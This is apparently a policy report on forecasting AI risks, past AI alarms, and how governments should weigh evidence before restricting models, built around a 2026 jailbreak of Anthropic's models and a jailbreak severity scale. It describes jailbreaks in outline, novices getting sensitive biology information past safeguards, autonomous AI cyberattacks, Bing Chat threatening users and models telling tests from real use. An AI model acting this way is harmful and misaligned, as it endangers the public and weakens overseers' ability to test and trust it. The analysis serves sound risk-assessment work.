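Experts on AI and biology have not been reliable forecasters either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more so than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

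Forecasters have improved since then, but less on hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most tests, including very hard mathematics. But models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. This supports the officials who said in the spring that governments should plan for better models than they had seen.

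Biology provides the clearest examples of experts erring in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

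The experts had also estimated how much such a result would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. By their own reasoning, an official who relied on the 0.3% figure would have underestimated the risk fivefold almost as soon as the experts gave it.

It is unclear whether experts then followed their own reasoning. Later in 2025, after o3's result, another panel of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters again put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions, so this does not prove that anyone failed to update. But it suggests that people more readily predict that a result would alarm them than react with alarm when it happens.

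The later panel made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to help novices a great deal with laboratory work when it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel's 77 members to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted the work with and without AI.

| Forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
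| AI matches a top team of virologists on the laboratory test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with only the internet finish three laboratory tasks | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices with AI as well finish them, whole panel | 27% | 5.2% |
| Same question, virologists only | 40% | 5.2% |
| Same question, superforecasters only | 16% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the tasks but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. However, the panel had only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that expertise made the forecasts worse, though better evidence that expertise was not enough to make them accurate.

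The panel reacted mildly to the results. Of the 65 members who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a mild reaction seems reasonable, because a trial of models from mid-2025 is weak evidence of what models will be able to do in 2028. The members' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

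In these cases, experts underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much the models would help novices in practice. If the same is true of computer security, officials were right to expect rapid progress, and practitioners were right to doubt that every improvement on a test would produce many more skilled criminals. But hacking differs from laboratory work because an AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, while a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells and the equipment.

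National security specialists and biologists may also disagree about the danger. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 33% of those who answered the question said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons, and another 37% expected it to within two to three years. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said this was more agreement than she usually heard from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Yet the virologists on Parry and colleagues' panel expected more novices to succeed than the other members did, with or without AI, so laboratory experience does not always make people doubt what a beginner can do.

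### Technical staff and the use of their advice

Experts have a much clearer advantage when testing can settle a question. For example, a competent tester can check, without forecasting anything, whether Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit in Amazon's report. Governments need people who can run these tests, or they have to trust the results that developers report.

Many of the specialists who responded to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought the US government had too few specialists of its own. Respondents said senior officials lacked technical expertise, and one described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several said the government could not test AI systems independently. Others thought their colleagues overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others. The researchers did not report how many people made each of these written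 comments. The complaint about testing is also overstated, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

But CAISI is small for the work it does. Ball estimates its budget at less than $10 million, and Anthropic committed about ten times that estimate in free use of its models to Project Glasswing alone. The European Commission's AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Legislators are in a weaker position still, because they cannot test models themselves and often hear from witnesses with a stake in the answer.

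Even good technical advice may not change what decision-makers say or do. Kendall and Jarvis relied on the same UK AISI evaluation as Ofcom but made Mythos sound like a much bigger jump. Technical skill doesn't prevent bad judgement about risk either. UK AISI, for example, kept giving stronger models open internet access.

None of these studies compares governments with many technical staff to governments with few, so they do not show that hiring more experts leads to better-calibrated decisions. Friedman's results suggest that feedback would matter too. The officials he surveyed improved after learning how often people like them were wrong, but most security agencies do not collect the data needed to give this feedback. An agency could start by having its testers and decision-makers write down a probability for each finding, such as the chance that a jailbreak will work on a harder task,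 and then checking their estimates against the test results. Friedman says running his survey and giving each participant individual feedback took about twenty minutes per class.

He also advises officials to compare several explanations instead of asking how likely one of them is. In 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Other evidence suggested, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. In June 2026, officials could have asked whether Amazon's technique unlocked everything Mythos could do, only the low-risk work that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, or something in between. They could have asked this without knowing how to write an exploit, but they would have needed someone with that knowledge to answer it.

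## How earlier alarms about AI turned out

Earlier alarms give mixed evidence on whether people overreact to AI. Three well-known warnings, about machine-written text, biological weapons and fabricated election media, did not come true as soon as people feared. But a reassurance from early 2024, that language models gave state hackers little help, was out of date within two years.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing as the harms the company had in mind. OpenAI also suggested that governments do more to track what AI systems could do. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

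OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. In the samples it read, about half of those on familiar subjects, such as Brexit, were reasonable. Others were absurd, describing things like fires burning under water. The company had not shown that such text would help a propagandist or a fraudster, and it admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic specialists reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

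No government restricted GPT-2. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019. By then it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded it could not know of every threat.

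This warning proved false for GPT-2 and premature for language models in general. By May 2024, OpenAI was closing the accounts of covert propaganda operations that used its newer models (*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, 2024). The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI register web addresses, set up servers and send phishing emails. A government that had restricted text generators in 2019 would have lived with the drawbacks for years before it saw much benefit.

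Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in 2026 looks similar to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, but Anthropic had much better evidence: working exploits, rather than speculation about what people might do with the model.

### Help with biological weapons

In 2023, students without scientific training in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had advised them on several of the steps. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

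The exercise could not support such a strong conclusion. It had no control group of students using only a search engine, so it did not measure how much AI helped beyond search, and nobody tested whether a beginner could act on the advice.

Officials took the general worry seriously. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required agencies to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The order did not take any chatbot off the market, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

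#### The trials of early 2024

Two trials with control groups then found little or no uplift. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. DailyAI reported that the teams with chatbots produced slightly less viable plans than the others, and that no team produced a workable one.

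Walsh (2024) thought RAND may have overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the trial tested only planning. The trial was also small, with one team for each combination of two chatbots and four scenarios, so one unusually good or bad team could have changed the result.

OpenAI's trial recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with access scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

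The two trials were better evidence than the classroom exercise, and they supported the sceptics. But they tested only the models available at the time. RAND's lead author, Christopher Mouton, warned that future models might provide the help that these had not.

#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Developers became more worried in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping users with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, prompted by the model's better results in its tests. The tests included small trials in which novices did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they had the model's help.

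In February 2026 researchers published two larger studies of models from about the same period, with very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information.

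*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. This is the trial whose result the virologists had forecast badly. Only nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, four from the half with AI and five from the half with only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests cannot explain the poor result. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

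So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

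One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which people cannot learn from a chatbot's text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as making the right choices at that step, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

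Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but confirming it would require a new trial with novices. RAND's published views have also shifted. In December 2025 it released *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that safety tests had relied too heavily on the assumption that practical skill is a barrier.

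So far, no publicly known biological attack has depended on a language model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped scientists from using its models for research that could have helped someone make a biological weapon. Volz notes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate. Anthropic also tightened the limits on such research in its newest models, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

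The lack of an attack is weak evidence either way. If the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, as biosecurity experts first estimated, the chance of three years passing without one would be 99%. At 1.5%, their estimate for more skilled AI, the chance would still be 96%. Officials can learn much more about this danger from trials than from waiting.

### Fabricated media in the 2024 elections

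In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*, in which nearly 1,500 surveyed experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The forum connected this risk to AI and to the many elections due in that period. The same month, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The call was a real example of what the forum feared, but nobody knew how common such fakes would become or how many voters they would fool.

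Officials responded with narrow measures. In February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million. Several states passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in election campaigns.

Studies after the 2024 elections found much less disruption than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in those elections. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI content had measurably changed the American result, but said it lacked the data to be sure. OpenAI had reported in May that the propaganda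 operations it shut down had not gained a significant audience through its services, although it was judging the misuse of its own product.

The November 2026 US midterms differed at least in how much campaigns used AI. Nieman Lab reported that month that, by one count, groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies about $60,000 in 2024, so the earlier alarm came before campaigns were using AI ads on any scale. Some of the 2026 material was deceptive, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-made videos, and more than 70% of them did not disclose that they used AI.

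Spending shows how widely campaigns used AI, but it doesn't show whether AI changed anyone's vote. The forecast for 2024 was wrong. It is too early to judge whether a similar forecast for 2026 would have been right.

### The reassurance about state hackers

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". In the fuller statement quoted by DIGIT, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with publicly available tools that did not use AI. The two companies had found no significant attacks that used language models, according to CyberMaterial's *OpenAI Cuts State Hacking Links* (2024).

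OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also had evidence, since it could see what the groups had asked its models to do and outside security experts had helped it test GPT-4. It limited the claim to its "current models" and warned that the threat was evolving, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Stops Hack Attempts by 5 State-Sponsored Cybercrime Groups*. The reassurance was probably correct at the time.

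It lasted about a year and a half. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in which Claude did much of the hacking. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were no longer using AI just to save time and had begun deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran.

By 2026 AI was giving attackers substantial help. The Russian group that Anthropic described in September used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, and a government agency in North Africa lost over 300,000 identity records to it. Google also warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

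In November Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out which flaw each fix repaired, then wrote and ran an exploit. The attackers seem to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not attribute the attack to a state, so the attack is not direct evidence about state hackers, but Google also reported that a group linked to China was building an automated attack system.

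In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers used before the software's maker knew of them. The monthly count had been 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. The rise was larger than the exploitation data for the first half of 2026 showed, and it came as Mythos-class skills were spreading. But this is one month's count from a company that sells security services, and it does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

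Nobody has shown that a government neglected its defences because of OpenAI's statement. The risk was that people would keep repeating a finding about GPT-4 after hackers had moved on to better models. RAND's null result on biological weapons has become outdated in much the same way. Officials should therefore treat any finding that a model is safe as provisional and repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

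### Why alarms are hard to score

| Case | What people heard | Harm soon afterwards | Harm by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Alarm | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months | Propagandists and hackers use later models |
| Biological weapons (2023) | Alarm | No known attack | No known attack, though models now help more in tests |
| Election media (2024) | Alarm | No evidence of a changed result | Wide use in campaigns, with unknown effects on votes |
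| State hackers (2024) | Reassurance | None identified at the time | Several serious espionage campaigns |

A successful response to a real danger looks exactly like a false alarm, which may be partly why alarm looks like the more common mistake in the table. Suppose officials act on ten warnings, five of which are about real dangers, and prevent four of those five. The public sees one disaster and nine warnings that came to nothing, although only five warnings were wrong. The $6 million fine over the New Hampshire robocall may have discouraged imitators in 2024, but nobody can count the calls they did not make. Anthropic likewise cannot count the weapons its biology safeguards prevented, because it does not know whether the scientists it stopped meant any harm.

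How accurate a warning looks also depends on when someone checks it. A forecast in 2019 that propagandists would soon use language models would have looked foolish in 2020 and sensible by 2024. Some early warnings still deserve criticism, because a warning with no deadline can never be proved wrong, and a government that acts five years too soon takes on real burdens before the threat arrives. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by naming a date and a measurable result, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-2.

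Famous cases are also a biased sample. People still discuss GPT-2 because OpenAI made a dramatic decision and then appeared to have been wrong. Quiet warnings that lead to quiet fixes get little coverage, and reassurances rarely make headlines even when they prove wrong. The choice of cases can easily change the result. For example, the sample could include Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, an alarm that later events made more credible, or the MIT ransomware paper, which practitioners discredited as soon as they examined it.

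Three failed alarms would prove very little even if they were a fair sample. Three in a row would fail about 6% of the time (0.4³) if such alarms were right 60% of the time, and 12.5% of the time if they were right half the time. The three are also not fully independent, because the alarms about GPT-2 and the 2023 chatbots both failed partly because the models were too weak to do what people feared. Models are no longer too weak to hack, so the failure of those alarms is a poor reason to dismiss one about a Mythos-class model.

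## How much evidence a response should need

Officials usually have to respond to a warning before anyone knows whether it is correct. How much evidence they should require first depends on what they plan to do. Asking a company for its test results requires far less evidence than shutting down its product. A shutdown that would stop most attacks also requires less evidence than one that attackers could easily get around.

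### The dispute over standards of proof

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future dangers from advanced AI, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in an essay that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence. They also called for research on marginal risk, which is close to what people in computer security call uplift. The argument for requiring strong evidence is that a strict rule is hard to undo, burdens people who would have used the technology safely, and may target the wrong danger.

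In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to that essay and to Newsom. They argue that demanding strong evidence can make evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a system can look safe until its first disaster.

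Casper and colleagues compare the demand for proof with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the California bill. The resemblance shows that people can misuse the argument, but not that the argument was wrong about AI, since there was already strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the essay's 17 authors had industry ties not disclosed in the essay. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't address the argument.

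Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including incident reports and outside risk assessments. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government testing institute.

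Both camps therefore have grounds to object to the June order against Anthropic. Officials imposed a substantive restriction within a day or so of hearing about the jailbreak, and because they kept their reasons secret, the order gave the public little new evidence.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks of process rules, though. They say the main downside of registering large models is some unnecessary paperwork, and don't mention that fear of a crackdown may discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks at all. They do anticipate part of this problem, and want to make documentation compulsory because companies already have a legal incentive not to write down dangers they notice.

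*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and its writers included both Bommasani and Casper.

The report gives several reasons why evidence arrives slowly. Tests before release don't reliably predict what happens in real use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from it. Developers keep much of what they know private. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. The report covers evidence from before December 2025, so it predates Mythos, but all of these problems came up again in 2026.

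Bengio and colleagues name the dilemma but make no policy recommendations. An official still has to estimate how large each mistake would be to judge which is worse in a particular case.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule is to act when p × e × L is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss if it is real and the government does nothing, e is the share of that loss the action would prevent, and C is what the action costs. This means p must be higher than C ÷ (e × L).

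Suppose a jailbreak might let criminals do $50 billion of damage, and shutting down the model would cost $0.5 billion in lost sales and work. All figures in this example are invented. The table shows how sure officials would need to be that the danger is real.

| Share of the loss the shutdown prevents (e) | Chance of danger needed to justify it (p) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
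| 1% | 100% |

If attackers have no good substitute for the model, e might be 50%, and a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify a response. If other models offer nearly the same help, e might be only 2%, and officials need to think the chance of danger is at least 50%. The potential damage is $50 billion in both cases.

Practitioners who called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws were making a claim about e. A dangerous model may not be worth restricting if other models can find the same flaws.

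The two sides also had different dangers in mind. For the work in Amazon's report, e was close to zero. For the full Mythos skills that officials feared, e would have been much larger, because few attackers had a substitute in June. But in that case p was the unknown chance that the technique reached those skills. By December anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, so the same order would prevent much less today.

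The figure for e should also be net. If a shutdown prevents 4% of the loss by hindering attackers but adds 3% because defenders leave more flaws unfixed, e is 1%, and the shutdown would break even only if the danger were certain.

Officials can also misjudge a shutdown by comparing it only with doing nothing. Suppose a new classifier would cost $20 million and prevent 40% of the loss, while the shutdown would prevent 50%. Choosing the shutdown over the classifier would prevent another 10% of the loss, or $5 billion, for an extra $480 million. The chance of danger would have to be at least 9.6% to justify the extra cost, almost five times the 2% in the table. A short shutdown may still make sense while engineers build a fix.

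### How far a finding should move belief

As with official warnings that rest on secret evidence, a finding should raise p only to the extent that it is more likely when the danger is real. Suppose officials start with a 10% chance that a jailbreak exposes dangerous skills. They then learn that researchers used it to find a few known flaws. A dangerous jailbreak would produce that result 95% of the time, and a harmless one 90% of the time. The chance of danger rises only from 10% to about 10.5%:

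(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

Now suppose instead that researchers use the jailbreak to get a complete attack that only a Mythos-class model could produce. A dangerous jailbreak might allow this 80% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, perhaps because the testers had misjudged how hard the task was. The chance of danger rises to 64%:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

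The known facts about Amazon's report look much more like the first result. It was also no surprise that somebody could get past Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own documentation described a jailbreak by UK AISI. The institute developed one that worked in a single exchange within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. So an official who had read the documentation already knew that skilled testers could bypass some of the safeguards, and should have learned little from hearing that Amazon could too.

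Waiting for a better test makes sense when its result could change the decision, as the two examples show. If e is 2%, officials need p to be above 50%. A result that leaves p at 10.5% doesn't justify a shutdown, but one that raises it to 64% does, so they should run the harder test first. If e is 50%, they need p to be above only 2%, and it is already about 10%. Even a negative result on the harder test would lower p only to about 2.3%, because the test would miss a dangerous jailbreak 20% of the time. Since neither result would change the decision, waiting would only delay the response.

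People who disagree about e will therefore disagree about whether the government should have waited, even if they agree about everything else. Classified evidence might raise p by showing that a hostile group was planning an attack, but it doesn't fully settle this disagreement. Outsiders can test whether a weaker model writes the same exploit.

### What the rule leaves out

Often nobody can give a good figure for p. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 2%, the rule can justify either acting or waiting. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probabilities for the risk from human-level AI because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". That objection is weaker for hacking, where there are records of how often attackers exploit flaws and how quickly companies fix them, but it still applies to anything a new model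 might be the first to do. When estimates vary this much, officials should probably look for steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as asking for more tests.

The rule also treats recoverable and unrecoverable losses the same way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a government cannot recall an open model or an exported chip, and that defences against biological weapons take a long time to build. Mythos was easier to deal with, since defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. A government that waits for strong evidence about a biological danger may get it too late to act on it, so it should respond to weaker evidence than it would need for a software flaw.

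Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, so a two-day pause for testing would have done far less harm than an open-ended ban. But even after a short ban ends, customers know they can lose access without warning, and later administrations have a precedent to follow.

C is a total, and the people who bear it are often not the people who benefit. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, which said that losing Anthropic's models had significantly affected its business. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned clients to trace every internal tool and automated workflow that might send a request to the banned models. The officials who issued the order bore none of these losses, but would have taken some of the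 blame for an attack. Developers have the opposite bias. As Bengio and colleagues note, many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company that releases a risky model keeps the revenue and bears only part of the damage. Because of these biases, neither officials nor developers are well placed to set the threshold alone.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from Anthropic and its partners has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

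- Capability gain is the uplift the jailbreak gives an attacker. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If the score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero.
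- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The total sets a minimum. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

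Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Capability gain is close to e in the decision rule. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, fixing one model prevents little, so a zero on this criterion can reasonably end the assessment. But this reasoning fails when several models have the same weakness. Suppose five models would each help an attacker equally well. A jailbreak of any one adds nothing to what the other four offer, so all five jailbreaks score zero and nobody has to fix anything, even though fixing all five might stop half of the attacks. The scale is therefore better suited to deciding whether to act against one model than to deciding what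 every developer should have to do.

#### Lessons from scoring software flaws

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the idea but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years American agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although they did not reflect whether anyone was using a flaw or could reach it. The newsletter cites research that found choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Practitioners later added a second system, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

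On 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 order, the government applied this lesson to its own computers. A directive described by CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Agencies must rank flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage it allows. Officials handling the jailbreak had no comparable list of criteria.

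Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's scale ignores where people use a model. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. This matters a lot to a company choosing what to deploy, but less to a government, which has to consider everyone who might use the model.

The newsletter's author also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer a neutral body to run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The author is a founding member of an OWASP scoring project that Anthropic, Google and several government agencies have also joined.

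Like Anthropic, CNAS proposes considering how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could get hold of the technique. It adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation, or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. This criterion would help with cases like Fable 5, where practitioners distinguished code that demonstrates a flaw from a fully autonomous attack.

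### Scoring the Amazon report

Anthropic's criteria narrow the disagreement over Amazon's jailbreak but do not remove it.

| Criterion | What the public evidence suggests | What assessors would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the work Amazon demonstrated, which weaker models could also do | Whether to score only that work or also what the technique might unlock on harder tasks |
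| Breadth | Above zero, since the technique exposed several flaws | Whether it works for other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Mixed, since the request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps | Whether those steps count here or reduce the capability gain |
| Discoverability | Anywhere from zero to full marks | Whether Amazon's confidentiality matters more than how easily others could think of asking a model to "fix this code" |

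Discoverability is the least clearly defined of the four in this case. It could score zero because Amazon was a trusted reporter and did not publish the technique, or the maximum because the request was so ordinary that an attacker could have found it by accident. The press had also described the technique by 15 June.

If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and none of this matters. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether assessors look beyond the work Amazon demonstrated. They would also have to decide whether a model such as GPT-5.5, which has its own safeguards, counts as a tool attackers already have.

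A fair assessor would probably score the demonstrated work zero, mark the score as provisional, and send the technique for testing on harder tasks. Both sides would then have had a specific question to answer on 12 June.

Even an agreed score would not have settled how the government should respond. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but the scale sets no threshold for government intervention. CNAS lists possible responses in rough order of severity, from fixing the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, but does not match them to particular scores. Officials would still need to estimate the downsides of each response and how much harm it would prevent.

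### The American review and the European powers

Executive Order 14409 gives the government a way to gather evidence before a release but doesn't set out how much evidence would justify a restriction. The 30 days of early access it allows were a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to try a jailbreak on harder tasks and compare the results with those from other models, which officials did not have time to do in June.

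Under the text in the Federal Register, nothing in the order's section on new models authorises compulsory licensing. That clause limits only the order, and the Commerce Department used older export powers when it told Anthropic to get a licence. The order also asked CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to strong models where appropriate, but ten days later the government cut off everyone's access to two such models.

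HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary, because a company that declines to take part might face export controls. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had shown the government its model before release. If companies can be banned whether or not they cooperate, the threat of a ban gives them less reason to take part.

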